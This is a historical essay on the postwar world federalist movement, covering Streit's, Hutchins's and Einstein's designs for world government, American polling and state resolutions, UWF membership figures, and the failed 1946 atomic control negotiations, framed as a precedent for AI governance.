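# The postwar world federalist movement as precedent and caution for global AI governance

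## What the world federalists argued and the governments they designed

World federalism is the view that states should hand some of their powers to a common world government and keep the rest. Between 1939 and the early 1950s it grew into a large movement centred in the United States. Its supporters traced war to sovereignty, a state's claim to answer to no higher legal authority, and concluded that only a government above the states could prevent war. After American atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, they argued that humanity could not risk another world war. The movement won considerable public and congressional support but lost most of it within a few years, and no world federation was formed. Writers on advanced AI have since treated the movement as a precedent or a warning.

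### The League, the veto and the American precedent

The federalists' argument began with the failure of the League of Nations, which the victors of the First World War had set up to keep the peace. The League could take most decisions only if every member at the meeting agreed, so any one of them could block action. *A History of Global Governance* (Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff, 2020) describes how weak enforcement failed to restrain Japan in Manchuria, Italy in Ethiopia or Germany in the Rhineland, and how members who disliked a resolution could simply leave, as Germany and Italy did. The United States never joined, because the Senate voted down the League's Covenant in March 1920. The book attributes the League's failure to the unanimity rule, weak enforcement and the nationalism of the members. Some people have blamed the American absence instead, but the book points out that the United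 States did join the United Nations and wars continued. The federalists of the 1940s thought much the same. If the American absence had caused the failure, a League that included the United States would have been enough, and there would have been no need for a new kind of institution.

The United Nations Charter of 1945 went further on paper. It let a Security Council use force, though only to stop a conflict or a threat to the peace. But each of the Council's five permanent members (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) holds a veto, so the Council cannot act against the states most able to start a world war. Every member state has one vote in the General Assembly, and a government may ignore most of what the Assembly recommends. The essayist E. B. White mocked the plan as fifty sovereign nations "solemnly sworn to prevent each other from committing aggression",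 as Yoder recalls in *The United World Federalists*, a 1972 history of the main American organisation.

Federalists considered both bodies confederations and argued that the world needed a federation. Their favourite example was the United States, where the thirteen former colonies first joined under the Articles of Confederation, which left each state sovereign. The Constitution of 1787 replaced the Articles with a central government whose laws bound citizens directly. *Union Now* (Streit, 1939) calls the looser form a "league" and the tighter one a "union", and distinguishes them in three ways. A league governs each people as a unit through its government, gives governments equal votes in making laws, and exists to protect the independence of states. A union governs individuals, has laws made by elected representatives roughly in proportion to population, and exists to protect the freedom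 of persons.

The world federalists argued that keeping the peace depended on whether law could be enforced against individuals rather than only against states. When a member state breaks a league's rules, the other members can only coerce its whole population, including people who opposed the breach, and in the extreme case that means war. A federation can instead put the individuals responsible for the breach on trial.

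### The argument before and after Hiroshima

Out of this contrast came an argument that nearly all world federalists shared:

1. No common law applies between sovereign states, so each must look to its own arms.
2. Each state's arms frighten the others, who arm in turn, and sooner or later some dispute turns into war.
3. Treaties and leagues cannot break the cycle, because they bind governments and leave each government's sovereignty intact.
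4. Atomic weapons make the next war intolerable.
5. States must therefore create a government that can enforce law on individuals and that holds more armed force than any of them.

Only the fourth step of the argument depended on the bomb. Streit had made the rest of the case in 1939, listing tariffs and collapsing currencies alongside war as harms of sovereignty. Wendell Willkie, the Republican presidential candidate of 1940, published *One World* in 1943, and according to the news site Common Dreams it sold 1.5 million copies in four months. In *The Anatomy of Peace* (1945), Reves argued that wars have a single cause, which is sovereign groups dealing with one another without common rules. That book also came out before Hiroshima, but most of its readers came afterwards. *The Scapegoat*, The Spectator's 1947 review of the British edition, cites the publishers as saying that the book's immense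 success began only after 6 August 1945.

In November 1945 the *Atlantic Monthly* published an article by Albert Einstein, the movement's most famous advocate, which *Time* reported was ghost-written by Raymond Swing. In the *New Zealand Herald*'s reprint, *Control of Atomic Bomb*, Einstein says that atomic energy "has not created a new problem" and has only made an old one more urgent. He did not expect an atomic war to end civilisation. He thought that perhaps two-thirds of the earth's people might die, but that enough books and thinking people would remain to start again. Two years later, however, he wrote of a threat to the continued existence of mankind.

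Some federalists warned about the harms of peace without law as well as those of war. Cord Meyer, a wounded Marine veteran who became the first president of the main American federalist organisation, argued in *Peace or Anarchy* (1947) that permanent preparation for war would centralise power and push the United States towards the kind of totalitarian state it was arming against.

The fourth step shows that leaving sovereignty intact has become more dangerous, but it gives no reason to think that rival governments will agree to give sovereignty up. A frightened state may well cling to its weapons. Federalists tended to overlook this problem. Throughout their writing, Yoder finds the conviction that there was no other choice and the belief that what was necessary was also possible. Einstein was at least explicit about what he was relying on when he wrote in 1945 that the bomb "may intimidate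 the human race into bringing order into its international affairs".

### Four answers to the same problem

Clarence Streit was an American newspaper correspondent who had reported on the League from Geneva since 1929. His plan began with fifteen democracies: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Africa, Ireland, France, Belgium, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. They would share citizenship, defence, a customs-free market, a currency, and a postal and communications system. The nations would keep all other powers, including any in doubt. Streit chose these countries partly because none had fought another for more than a century, and partly because their combined power would deter even a joint attack by Germany, Italy and Japan. Other countries could join once their own people had made them democracies, until the Union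 covered the world.

Two elected chambers would legislate. Streit proposed a five-member Board instead of a president, with the public electing three members and each chamber electing one. The Board would delegate most executive power to a premier, whom either chamber could remove. The constitution would take effect among the countries that ratified it once any ten of the fifteen, or the United States, the United Kingdom and France alone, had done so.

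A reviewer in The Spectator (1939) doubted that a scheme which had suited thirteen colonies, with three million people and hardly a dozen years of independence behind them, would fit populous states on four continents. The plan's claim to be democratic was a worse problem. By Streit's own figures, the fifteen democracies had nearly 300 million citizens but governed nearly half of mankind. Their colonies would pass to the Union, and the inhabitants would have no vote in Union elections until the Union had prepared their countries for admission. Streit wrote that admitting India's "politically inexperienced millions" on equal terms would prevent the Union altogether, and he defended their exclusion by comparing it to the American founders' acceptance of slavery.

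Emery Reves wrote more about the causes of war than about how to design a world government, but his diagnosis had practical implications. He thought the United Nations, if it was a half step towards world government at all, was a half step in the wrong direction, because it enshrined the national sovereignty he blamed for war.

The United World Federalists (UWF) took a more accommodating line. They wanted to turn the United Nations into a federation, and supported it in the meantime. The organisation was founded on 23 February 1947, when five groups merged at Asheville, North Carolina, according to *United World Federalists (U.S.)* in the archival catalogue SNAC. Its full name was United World Federalists for World Government with Limited Powers Adequate to Prevent War. The UWF campaigned for a resolution that came before Congress in 1949. Lopez-Claros and colleagues quote the resolution,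 which called for a federation open to any nation, with "definite and limited powers" sufficient to keep the peace and stop aggressors.

This government was to be "limited" to preventing war, but it would have had broad powers and been better armed than any of its members. The international movement met at Montreux, Switzerland, in August 1947 and listed what a federation would need. WFM-IGP's *Montreux Declaration* (1947) called for courts and police acting directly on individuals, supranational armed forces, national disarmament down to the level of internal policing, federal ownership and control of atomic development, and revenue raised independently of state taxes.

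The UWF's thinkers were more cautious about settling disputes. *The Development of United World Federalist Thought and Policy* (1955) summarises a 1953 plan by Grenville Clark, a vice-president of the UWF, and the lawyer Louis Sohn. The plan limited a court's compulsory jurisdiction to legal disputes. A World Equity Tribunal would make recommendations on all other disputes, backed only by prestige and public opinion. A state with a political grievance would therefore have lost its army without gaining a body that could grant it redress.

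The most ambitious design, a constitution for a "Federal Republic of the World", started from grievances. A committee around Robert Hutchins, chancellor of the University of Chicago, and the writer G. A. Borgese worked on it from November 1945 to July 1947. *Preliminary Draft of a World Constitution* (Hutchins, Borgese and colleagues, 1948) declares in its preamble that peace and justice "stand or fall together", and it bases the republic's powers on that principle. The republic would tax, issue money through a World Bank, regulate commerce, supervise migration laws, take over transnational monopolies at a just price, and help poorer states pay for schools and social security. Earth, water, air and energy would be the common property of the human race.

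The draft proposed a Federal Convention of directly elected delegates, which would choose a President for a single six-year term and a Council of 99 to make laws. The President would appoint a Grand Tribunal of sixty justices, subject to a veto by two-thirds of the Council. The runner-up in a separate vote of the Convention would become Tribune of the People, who would defend individuals and minorities against the world government.

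A Chamber of Guardians would have exclusive control of armed force. Its voting members would be the President, as chairman, and six members of the Council, and a former president would attend without a vote. No one with active or professional military rank could serve, and at most two of the seven voting Guardians could come from the same region. The Chamber would set limits on the size and technological level of every state's domestic militia, and only the world government could maintain forces or make arms above those limits.

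Despite these precautions, the President would have been chief executive, chief justice and chairman of the body that controlled the army. To limit this power, Hutchins and colleagues relied on a single term, a rule against two successive presidents from the same region, and impeachment, which needed the votes of three-quarters of both the Council and the Tribunal. Impeachment was a weaker safeguard than it looks because the President would appoint the Tribunal.

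### Counting the votes

Control of these governments would have depended on how their designers counted people. Streit allowed one deputy in his lower house for each million inhabitants "or major fraction thereof". Hutchins and colleagues used the same rule for delegates to the Convention, allowing one for each million or fraction above half a million. The results differ because Streit applied the rule only to self-governing member states.

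The table takes the populations of the four Western countries from Streit's seat numbers and uses a round 350 million for India after partition. Senate seats follow Streit's draft constitution, which gives two seats to a state of under 25 million people and two more for each further 25 million or major fraction. The United States, with 126 million people, has 101 million above the first 25 million, so it gets four additional pairs of senators, for a total of ten.

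| Country (millions of people) | Streit: House | Streit: Senate | Hutchins and colleagues: Convention | One state, one vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (126) | 126 | 10 | 126 | 1 |
| United Kingdom (47) | 47 | 4 | 47 | 1 |
| France (42) | 42 | 4 | 42 | 1 |
| New Zealand (about 2) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| India (350) | 0 | 0 | 350 | 1 |

An American delegation would outnumber New Zealand's by 63 to 1 in either popular chamber and by 5 to 1 in Streit's Senate, whereas the two countries are equal in the United Nations General Assembly. Streit's House would have 277 deputies from the fifteen founders (the book prints 287, an addition error), leaving the Americans thirteen seats short of a majority. Streit argued that deputies from separate districts would split along party lines, and that every country that joined later would dilute the American share. In the Convention, India would hold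 350 of the five countries' 567 seats, or 62 per cent, against 22 per cent for the United States. Population figures a few years newer would change little. Farmer's *Plan for Representation in World Constituent Assembly at Geneva, 1950* applied one delegate per million to the census and gave the United States 131.

No American government was likely to accept a legislature whose seats were allotted as the Convention's were, and the Chicago committee did not propose one. The Convention would meet for thirty days every third year, largely to hold elections. Hutchins and colleagues divided the world into nine electoral regions, among them "Atlantis" (the United States and any kindred nations that chose to join it), "Eurasia" (Russia and its associates) and India. Each region's delegates would nominate 27 candidates for the Council, and the whole Convention would elect nine of them, so India's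 region and the American one would have nine guaranteed seats each, whatever their populations. Another eighteen members, nominated by worldwide organisations, could come from any region. Because delegates from everywhere would vote on every list, a candidate from Atlantis would need support from delegates in Asia.

### Einstein and the absent Soviet Union

All these rules assumed that the great powers would join. Einstein's proposals show this assumption weakening. In 1945 he wanted the United States to keep the secret of the bomb from the United Nations and the Soviet Union, and to announce at once that it would give the secret to a world government. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain would found that government and commit all their military strength to it. He wanted the Soviets to write the first draft of the constitution because they lacked the bomb and distrusted those who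 had it. One negotiator from each country would then settle the text, since he thought a group of six or seven would probably fail. Smaller nations could join afterwards or safely stay out.

Einstein admitted that he feared the tyranny of a world government, but he feared another war more. The government he proposed would control all military matters. It could also intervene in countries where a minority oppressed the majority, because such oppression created the instability that leads to war. He gave Argentina and Spain as examples. He conceded that a minority ruled the Soviet Union too, but he did not think conditions there threatened world peace. This exemption is hard to justify on principle, but it had a clear practical reason, since his plan could not begin without Moscow.

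By the autumn of 1947, talks on international control of atomic energy had stalled. Einstein set out a second plan in an open letter, *To the General Assembly of the United Nations* (1947), reprinted by The Mahurangi Magazine. He proposed that the Assembly stand above the Security Council, that the peoples of the world elect its delegates directly, and that it stay in session throughout the transition to world government. He thought the Soviet Union might change its mind once it saw that such a government was really being formed. If it still refused, he argued, the other countries should go ahead without it, but "only after all efforts have been made in utmost sincerity".

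Einstein said this "partial world government" would have to include at least two-thirds of the world's major industrial and economic areas. It should stay open to Russia on equal terms and admit outside observers to its meetings, and it must never act as an alliance against the rest of the world. He argued that such a strong body could safely give up military secrecy. But its strength would also have been alarming, because Moscow would have found it hard to tell a federation with most of the world's industry and the American bomb from an alliance. The only evidence Einstein offered of the difference was the open membership and the observers.

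Einstein also insisted that membership be permanent. In his *Atlantic* article of November 1947, excerpted in The Dish's *Einstein Writes* (2008), he said he would forbid secession and accepted that this carried a risk of civil war. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, another supporter of international government, was less patient with the Soviets. He wrote to Einstein that month that he had no "hope of reasonableness in the Soviet government", according to the archive catalogue BRACERS's *Record Detail for 76414*.

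### How much power, and over whom

Federalists argued about what powers a world government should have before they argued about Russia. Minimalists wanted to limit it to preventing war, while maximalists also wanted it to pursue justice and economic welfare. Meyer favored the minimal version because he thought the world was too divided for anything else. He argued that a federation could be strong within one narrow field and leave each member its own culture and economic system. The Chicago committee thought such a government would not keep the peace for long, since injustice causes war and a police force cannot remove injustice. Each side had found a real weakness in the other's plan. Every added power gave some state another reason to stay out, but a government with soldiers and no way to redress grievances would have had to suppress by force any disputes it could not settle.

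World federalists disagreed just as sharply about which countries should join. Streit's followers, who campaigned after the war for an Atlantic union, held that only like-minded peoples could share a government and that the democracies could federate at once. The UWF replied that Streit's followers misunderstood the purpose of government. Alan Cranston, the UWF's president in 1950, said that people set up governments because they have to live together and find it difficult to do so peacefully. Chester Bowles, another supporter, thought that a world government's job was to keep Russia and America apart. The political scientist F. L. Schuman warned that a federation of one bloc would be more likely to cause a war than to prevent one. At its first General Assembly, the UWF dissociated itself "most explicitly" from anyone who wanted to exclude the Soviet Union or would be glad to see it stay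 out.

*The Development of United World Federalist Thought and Policy* reports that positions in the two disputes were very closely correlated. Those who wanted every nation to join tended to want a government with few powers, while those willing to start with some nations tended to want one with more. This makes sense, because the less a government does, the less its members need to have in common. The Chicago draft broke the pattern by combining a long list of powers with a region reserved for Russia, so it required extensive agreement among people who were especially unlikely to agree.

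The UWF supported universal membership for about four years. Its assembly reaffirmed that position in 1950, the year the Korean War began. In 1951, as Yoder records, it endorsed a partial federation in case the Soviet Union could not or would not take part. Einstein had proposed something close to this in 1947.

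## Polls, votes and membership: how large the support was and how fast it fell

The UWF's support was already falling in 1951, when it accepted that a federation might have to begin without the Soviet Union. Two years earlier, it could point to majorities in national polls, large referendum victories in two states, resolutions from about twenty state legislatures, and sponsorship by more than a fifth of the members of each house of Congress. But most of this support did not commit anyone to act, and even the highest estimate of the UWF's membership is 60,000.

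### What Americans told the pollsters

The polls of the 1940s seem to contradict one another. In the autumn of 1945 a large majority of Americans wanted to keep the secret of the atomic bomb from the United Nations, but a year later a majority favored giving up national armed forces. The table lists the main questions from Gallup, Roper and the National Opinion Research Center (NORC). Yoder uses the last two results to show the movement's popularity, taking the Gallup figure from *Newsweek* and the Roper figure from a letter to the *New York Times* by Cord Meyer, then president of the UWF.

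| Date | Pollster | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1945 | Gallup | Should the UN Security Council control the secret of making atomic bombs, or should the United States keep it? | UN 14%, United States 73% |
| October 1945 | Gallup | The same question | UN 17%, United States 71% |
| November 1945 | NORC | For its defense, should the country rely more on making better atomic bombs than others, or on the world organization's ability to stop anyone using them? | Own bombs 43%, world organization 48% |
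| December 1945 | NORC | If the world organization tries to prevent the use of atomic bombs, which has the best chance of working: a world police force armed with them, or a world government that bans them? | Police force 31%, world government 54% |
| 1946 | Gallup | Should the United States join in abolishing national armed forces and leave peacekeeping to an international police force? | For 52%, against 24% |
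| 1948 | Roper | Should the United States take the first steps to turn the UN into a strong federation? | For 63% |

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of early efforts to govern atomic energy, concludes that public opinion was not "entirely coherent". It describes the 17 per cent as support for international control through the Security Council, and contrasts it with the 67 per cent who wanted the great powers, including Russia, to agree never to use atomic bombs. That description is too broad, because Gallup asked only whether the United States should keep a secret it already held or give it to the Security Council. A person could want to keep the secret and still favor a law that denied the bomb to every country.

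NORC's December question described such a law, under which the proposed world government would let no country, "not even our own," make atomic bombs and would enforce the ban with a worldwide detective force. The 54 per cent who chose it did not necessarily favor it, because NORC had asked which of two methods would work better if the world organization made the attempt, and someone who disliked both could still pick one. When NORC asked what the country should rely on for its defense, the two sides were almost level.

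Other answers suggest that the public accepted only part of the federalists' argument. In December 1945, 83 per cent told NORC that another world war would bring a very real danger of atomic bombs killing most of the world's city dwellers. But in October, 47 per cent had told Gallup that the bomb made another world war less likely, and only 18 per cent thought it made one more likely. Zaidi and Dafoe cite a 1947 poll in which a majority thought that atomic bombs made war less likely, yet were willing to start an atomic war. The federalists said that the bomb made world government urgent, but people who expected the bomb itself to keep the peace had much less reason to give up sovereignty.

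The later questions also left out most of what a world government would require of Americans. As Yoder reports it, Gallup's 1946 question named one large sacrifice, the national armed forces, but it did not mention taxes, conscription, immigration or obedience to a world law that overrode the Constitution. Time's wartime article *Freedom from Attack* listed all of these as things Americans would refuse. It described a world government drafting an American's son to serve under a Polish general in the Balkans. The article was an editorial judgment that was not based on a poll, but it shows how many consequences a respondent could overlook when approving of "an international police force."

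Meyer presented Roper's 63 per cent as an increase in support, but Gallup had asked about disarmament and Roper about strengthening the UN, so the eleven-point difference does not establish a trend. Taking the first steps towards a federation would also have committed the United States to little, since it could still reject whatever emerged. Some respondents may simply have been disappointed with the UN. Within a year of Japan's surrender, Gallup found that fewer than half of American voters were satisfied with the UN's progress.

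Politicians and experts also gave encouraging answers. In 1946, 65 candidates for Congress replied to a questionnaire about turning the UN into a federation that could legislate by majority vote. Yoder reports that 53 approved, two approved with qualifications, seven disapproved and three were undecided. The sample was small, since the House alone has 435 seats, and candidates who liked the idea may have been more likely to reply. In a survey of editors, scholars and church leaders by Arthur Kornhauser of Columbia University, nobody wanted the United States to leave international organizations, but only 11 per cent thought international sovereignty could come within five years.

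Together the polls suggest that a majority of Americans liked the general idea of a stronger world authority. They show little about how many would have supported a particular constitution, and nothing about whether other countries would have joined. Pollsters could not freely question people in the Soviet Union, and even if they could have, the answers might have revealed little about what Stalin's government would accept.

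### Votes that bound no one

Voting in a referendum took more effort than answering a pollster, and the federalists won their referendums easily. Massachusetts voters endorsed their position by about nine to one. Connecticut held its referendum alongside the presidential election in November 1948, and 92 per cent voted in favor, 130,548 to 11,467. Yoder took these figures from an article in the *New Republic*. About 142,000 people voted on the question in a state of some two million, so most presidential voters did not vote on world government. The result shows overwhelming approval among those who answered and very little organized opposition, but not what the other voters thought. It was not binding on the state or federal government.

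The campaign in the state legislatures owed a great deal to Robert Lee Humber, a North Carolina attorney who persuaded his own state's legislature to endorse world federation in 1941 and then lobbied others. Yoder counts sixteen successes by 1948, and Wittner (2009), in *Who's Afraid of World Government?*, counts twenty by mid-1949. Wofford, in *Global Risk*, says more than half of the legislatures passed some such resolution between 1941 and 1951, which would mean at least 25 of the 48 states. The three totals cover different periods, so they may all be right. They also combine resolutions that asked for quite different things.

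The most demanding measures were applications for a constitutional convention. Under Article V of the Constitution, Congress must call a convention to propose amendments if two-thirds of the state legislatures apply for one. North Carolina applied on 20 April 1949, and one of its senators had the text printed in the Congressional Record (1949). The legislature wanted amendments that would let the United States negotiate a world constitution, "subject to later ratification", or ratify one produced by the UN or a world convention. Even these legislators, who went further than most, had kept a chance to refuse the finished document. California, Connecticut, Florida, Maine and New Jersey also applied that year, according to Hartford Business Journal's *State House unanimously agrees*. The six applications were far short of the 32 then required.

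In 1949, Wittner writes, nine governors and about fifty mayors proclaimed a World Government Week, and 45 national organizations backed turning the UN into a world government. These included the United Auto Workers, the National Grange, the Junior Chamber of Commerce, the Young Democrats and the Young Republicans. This range of supporters makes it hard to call the movement fringe, but it also suggests that the proposal was still vague enough for groups with very different interests to support it.

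The movement came closest to influencing national policy with the congressional resolution of 1949, which declared world federation a "fundamental objective" of American foreign policy. Twenty-two of the 96 senators sponsored it, including Charles Tobey. In the House, Wittner counts 91 members who introduced it (64 Democrats and 27 Republicans), while Yoder reports more than a hundred committed sponsors. Yoder's figure comes from a late-August magazine article, so it may include members who joined after the resolution was introduced. In June, 8,000 people attended a UWF rally for the resolution at Madison Square Garden.

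Sponsors risked less than these numbers suggest. The House version was a concurrent resolution, which Congress uses to state an opinion without the force of law. *To seek development of the United Nations into a world federation* (House Committee on Foreign Affairs, 1950) records the hearings on it, held on 12 and 13 October 1949. That July, members of both houses had introduced a competing resolution in favor of a union of the North Atlantic democracies. Neither house adopted the world federalist resolution, and its supporters did not change American policy.

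### The states change their minds

The legislatures began withdrawing their support soon afterwards. Maryland had endorsed world federation in 1943 and again in 1949, but its legislators repealed both resolutions in 1951. Their reasons appear in Archives of Maryland's *Session Laws, 1951*. They objected to an attempt to "merge the sovereignty of the United States" into a world government that would enforce its law on individuals and tax them directly. Federalists had openly called for enforcement on individuals and independent revenue at Montreux in 1947, two years before Maryland's second endorsement. The legislators also complained that the world government would take over its members' national debts and gold reserves, which went well beyond the UWF's program of limited powers.

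North Carolina, the first state to endorse the idea, also withdrew its application in 1951. A report on convention applications held by the Reagan Library attributes the withdrawal to changed world conditions since the Second World War. By February 1952 the Virginia Senate had also reversed itself, because world government would "entail the surrender of national sovereignty", as the UWF's own newspaper reported. Surrendering sovereignty had been the point of the proposal from the beginning, so the legislators were not reacting to anything new in it. They may not have looked closely the first time, or supporting it may have become politically dangerous during the Korean War and the anticommunist campaigns at home.

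Yoder writes that the legislatures reversed themselves "one by one" but does not say how many did so. Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia clearly did, and their reversals show that the withdrawals were under way by 1951. But Connecticut's 1949 application remained in force until 2025, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *Resolution Rescinding Previous Applications of the General Assembly* (2025). The state's House voted 145 to 0 to rescind it on 28 April 2025, and Plural Policy's *HJ 49* (2025) dates the Senate's agreement to 8 May. The Hartford Business Journal reported that one representative told the chamber he was embarrassed not to have known about the application. For some states, then, an old resolution is evidence of neglect rather than lasting support.

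### Members, chapters and money

Membership is a better measure of commitment, because members chose each year whether to pay the three-dollar dues. The UWF's founding groups had about 18,000 members in 1947. In 1949, according to Yoder, the UWF had 45,000 members in 720 local chapters. If Roper's 63 per cent applied to all American adults, some sixty million people agreed with the UWF's aim, but fewer than one in a thousand of them joined the organization.

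Estimates of UWF's peak membership vary. Wittner puts it at 47,000 in 1949 and Wofford at nearly 50,000, and both give 720 chapters. Yoder cites the highest figure, 60,000, from D. M. H. Cowden, the head of a UWF chapter, who was recalling the size the organization "once had". The most likely range for 1949 is 45,000 to 50,000, because a contemporary count is more reliable than a recollection. Even 60,000 members would have been a tiny share of the public.

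In November 1948 Meyer announced that the UWF would spend $550,000 on expansion, aiming for a chapter in every community. Dues from 45,000 members would have raised only $135,000 a year, so the plan also needed wealthy donors.

The decline was slow at first. By 1951 the UWF had lost about a tenth of its 1949 membership, but it still had about 40,000 members and an income of more than $180,000. By 1956 it was down to about 17,000 members and $65,000, according to figures that Yoder takes from a *New York Times* report of June that year. Most of the members left after the first states had withdrawn their resolutions, which suggests that politicians abandoned the cause sooner than activists did. It is harder to judge how many of the people who had only told a pollster that they approved also changed their minds, because most of them had never joined a federalist group.

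Cowden put the UWF's lowest membership of the 1950s at 15,000. Membership recovered only slightly. In 1962 the UWF recruited 3,000 new members but lost 2,000 who did not renew, and when Yoder wrote in 1972 it had about 20,000.

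## Why no world federation came: diplomacy, critics and the Cold War

The great powers had failed to agree on something much smaller than a world federation before the UWF existed, so the UWF's losses in the 1950s cannot explain why no federation came. On 30 December 1946, eight weeks before the merger at Asheville, delegates at the United Nations voted on an American plan for international control, the 1940s term for putting atomic energy under binding international regulation or ownership. Ten countries voted in favor, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. No such plan could work without Soviet participation, so the abstentions amounted to a veto.

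### The American plan and the Soviet reply

In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes set up a committee under Dean Acheson, his under secretary, and David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority. A board of consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote most of the committee's report. The consultants thought inspection alone would fail. If governments could lawfully run plants whose product would fuel either a reactor or a bomb, inspectors would have to catch them diverting material. But if only an international body could run such plants, inspectors could prove a violation just by finding one run by a government.

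The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946 proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. As Zaidi and Dafoe describe it, the authority would control all the raw materials, run the mines, refineries and dangerous plants, and do its own research, including on weapons. Countries could keep licensed power stations that ran on "denatured" fuel, which the consultants believed would be very hard to turn into a bomb. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no single country would inherit them all if the authority collapsed. The United States would hand over its atomic program in stages once the authority existed, but the report did not say whether the UN would destroy the American bombs or keep them for its own use. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, and some scientists soon objected, correctly, that denaturing was impractical.

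President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report and changed it substantially. He proposed returning mining and refining to private industry and abolishing the Security Council veto in atomic matters. He also demanded swift, certain punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and wanted the process to begin with a survey of Soviet atomic resources.

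The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered Baruch's speech a few days later, on 19 June 1946. His plan would have banned atomic weapons and required their destruction within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each state would punish violations under its own laws. One UN committee would organize the exchange of scientific information and another would monitor compliance, both under a Security Council that kept its veto.

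### Who would have to take the first risk

Each plan required the other side to expose itself first. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, compared the talks to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its technical progress and of its uranium and thorium. Baruch wanted to see both before the United States decided whether to go on playing. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, since the United States could have stopped after the survey, having given up very little. Gromyko's plan reversed the order, requiring the United States to destroy its bombs within three months, with little beyond Soviet law to stop Stalin from building his own. American officials were also counting on the bomb to offset the Soviet armies in Europe.

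Einstein had seen part of this difficulty in 1945. Time's *Einstein on Politics* quotes his objection that, during gradual steps, the United States would keep its atomic secret and convince nobody who lacked it. Doing everything at once would have avoided the quarrel over which step came first, but required far more trust than either government had.

A fairer timetable would still have left the problem of inspection. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have made the Soviet Union feel exposed to attack. Openness might have been awkward for the Americans too. One military plan of January 1946 assumed that they had 196 bombs, when they had about seven.

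The two governments also disagreed about voting. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought Baruch's fight over the veto was pointless, because if a great power broke the treaty the others could go to war whether the Council approved or not. They were right about enforcement, but Moscow had reasons to value the veto anyway. Yoder cites an editor of the *Christian Century* who explained them in 1948. The League had excluded the Soviet Union, then admitted it and then expelled it, and in the General Assembly the United States controlled many more votes than the communist bloc. Without a veto, a majority might give its blessing to an atomic attack on Russia. The vote of December 1946, in which only Poland joined the Soviet abstention, showed how such a majority might look. (Zaidi and Dafoe place that vote in the Security Council, which had only eleven members. Twelve votes fit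 the UN Atomic Energy Commission, which also included Canada, and BRACERS names the commission, although it dates the vote to 1947.)

By the time of the vote, neither government expected to succeed. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the Americans had given up hope by mid-1946 and that both sides kept talking for propaganda. Einstein (1947), in *Atomic War or Peace*, partly blamed Washington for making only a conditional offer, on terms the Soviet Union would not accept. He was right about the terms, but better ones would probably have failed too. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up building his own bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe think agreement would have required radically different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in the fall of 1945. They admit that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones.

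### How far it was a world government

In one respect the plan came close to what the federalists would ask for at Montreux the following year. An international authority would have controlled dangerous plants on national soil, and under Baruch's version no state could have vetoed penalties for violations.

But the authority would have had no elected legislature and no power to tax, and it would have left every country's conventional forces alone. Its final sanction was war against a state, which was what federalists thought was wrong with leagues. The negotiations therefore showed only that the great powers would not give up sovereignty over one new industry, whereas the federalists wanted them to give up their armies as well.

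A federalist could answer that the narrow plan was the harder one to accept, because a country that still expects war will want to keep its best weapon. Groves likewise held that the United States could give up the bomb only after someone had outlawed war and could enforce the law, but unlike the federalists, he did not believe that anyone could.

### Einstein and the Soviet scientists

Late in 1947 four prominent Soviet scientists, Sergei Vavilov, A. N. Frumkin, A. F. Ioffe and N. N. Semyonov, answered Einstein's letter to the General Assembly with an open letter titled "Dr. Einstein's Mistaken Notions". They called world government a slogan behind which capitalist monopolies sought to dominate other countries. They wrote that the Soviet people had fought off foreign armies after the revolution and again after 1941, and would not give up the independence they had defended. The scientists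 doubted that direct elections to the Assembly would express the will of the people in colonies or in capitalist countries. They also thought Einstein's suggestion that other countries go ahead if Moscow refused served the Soviet Union's enemies.

In his 1948 reply, Einstein accepted that Soviet suspicion had historical grounds. He shared much of the scientists' dislike of capitalism but would not blame it for every political evil. He found it odd that such firm opponents of anarchy in economic life would defend unlimited sovereignty, which he saw as anarchy between states. He thought avoiding total destruction had to come before every other aim.

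This was a good answer about sovereignty but a weaker one about power. A Soviet official could agree with all of it and still expect to be outvoted. Some Americans feared Soviet domination instead. Sumner Welles, a former under secretary of state, warned in 1946 against joining a "World Union of Soviet Socialist Republics". Green (2003), in *Albert Einstein*, observes that Western rulers tended to see world government as a communist plot, while the Soviet Union saw it as a facade for Western imperialism. They could not both be right about who would dominate, but a serious chance of losing a vote on its own survival was reason enough for a great power to stay out.

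Einstein kept hoping that self-interest would change Soviet minds. History News Network's *Albert Einstein's letters on how to deal with the USSR* quotes a 1948 letter to the psychoanalyst Walter Marseille. In it, Einstein predicted that Russia would probably join without compulsion once it saw that aggression gained nothing and membership had advantages. Those advantages would have had to outweigh the risks of being a permanent minority, and nothing Washington offered in 1946 came close to doing so.

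### Whether a community must come first

The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr thought the federalists misunderstood how governments come about. In "The Illusion of World Government", published in *Foreign Affairs* in April 1949, he argued that people cannot create a government just by deciding to have one, and that a government can do only a little to unite a divided community. In his view, most people obey the law out of habit and shared loyalty, so the police only have to deal with the exceptions and cannot hold together a community that has split.

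Niebuhr also disputed the federalists' favorite precedent, the union of the thirteen American states. Those states had already fought a common enemy, and the framers of the Constitution were making an existing union "more perfect". He agreed that the fear of atomic war drew nations together, but he thought the fear of a particular enemy was stronger. He knew of no peoples who had formed a community because they feared each other.

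The historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr. went further in *The Vital Center* (1949), writing that American unity owed less to the Constitution than to the Civil War. Oppenheimer, whose own plan stopped well short of world government, cited the Civil War in a similar argument against Einstein. The objection is strong because the federation that world federalists admired most had broken down over slavery and held together only through a war that killed more than 600,000 people.

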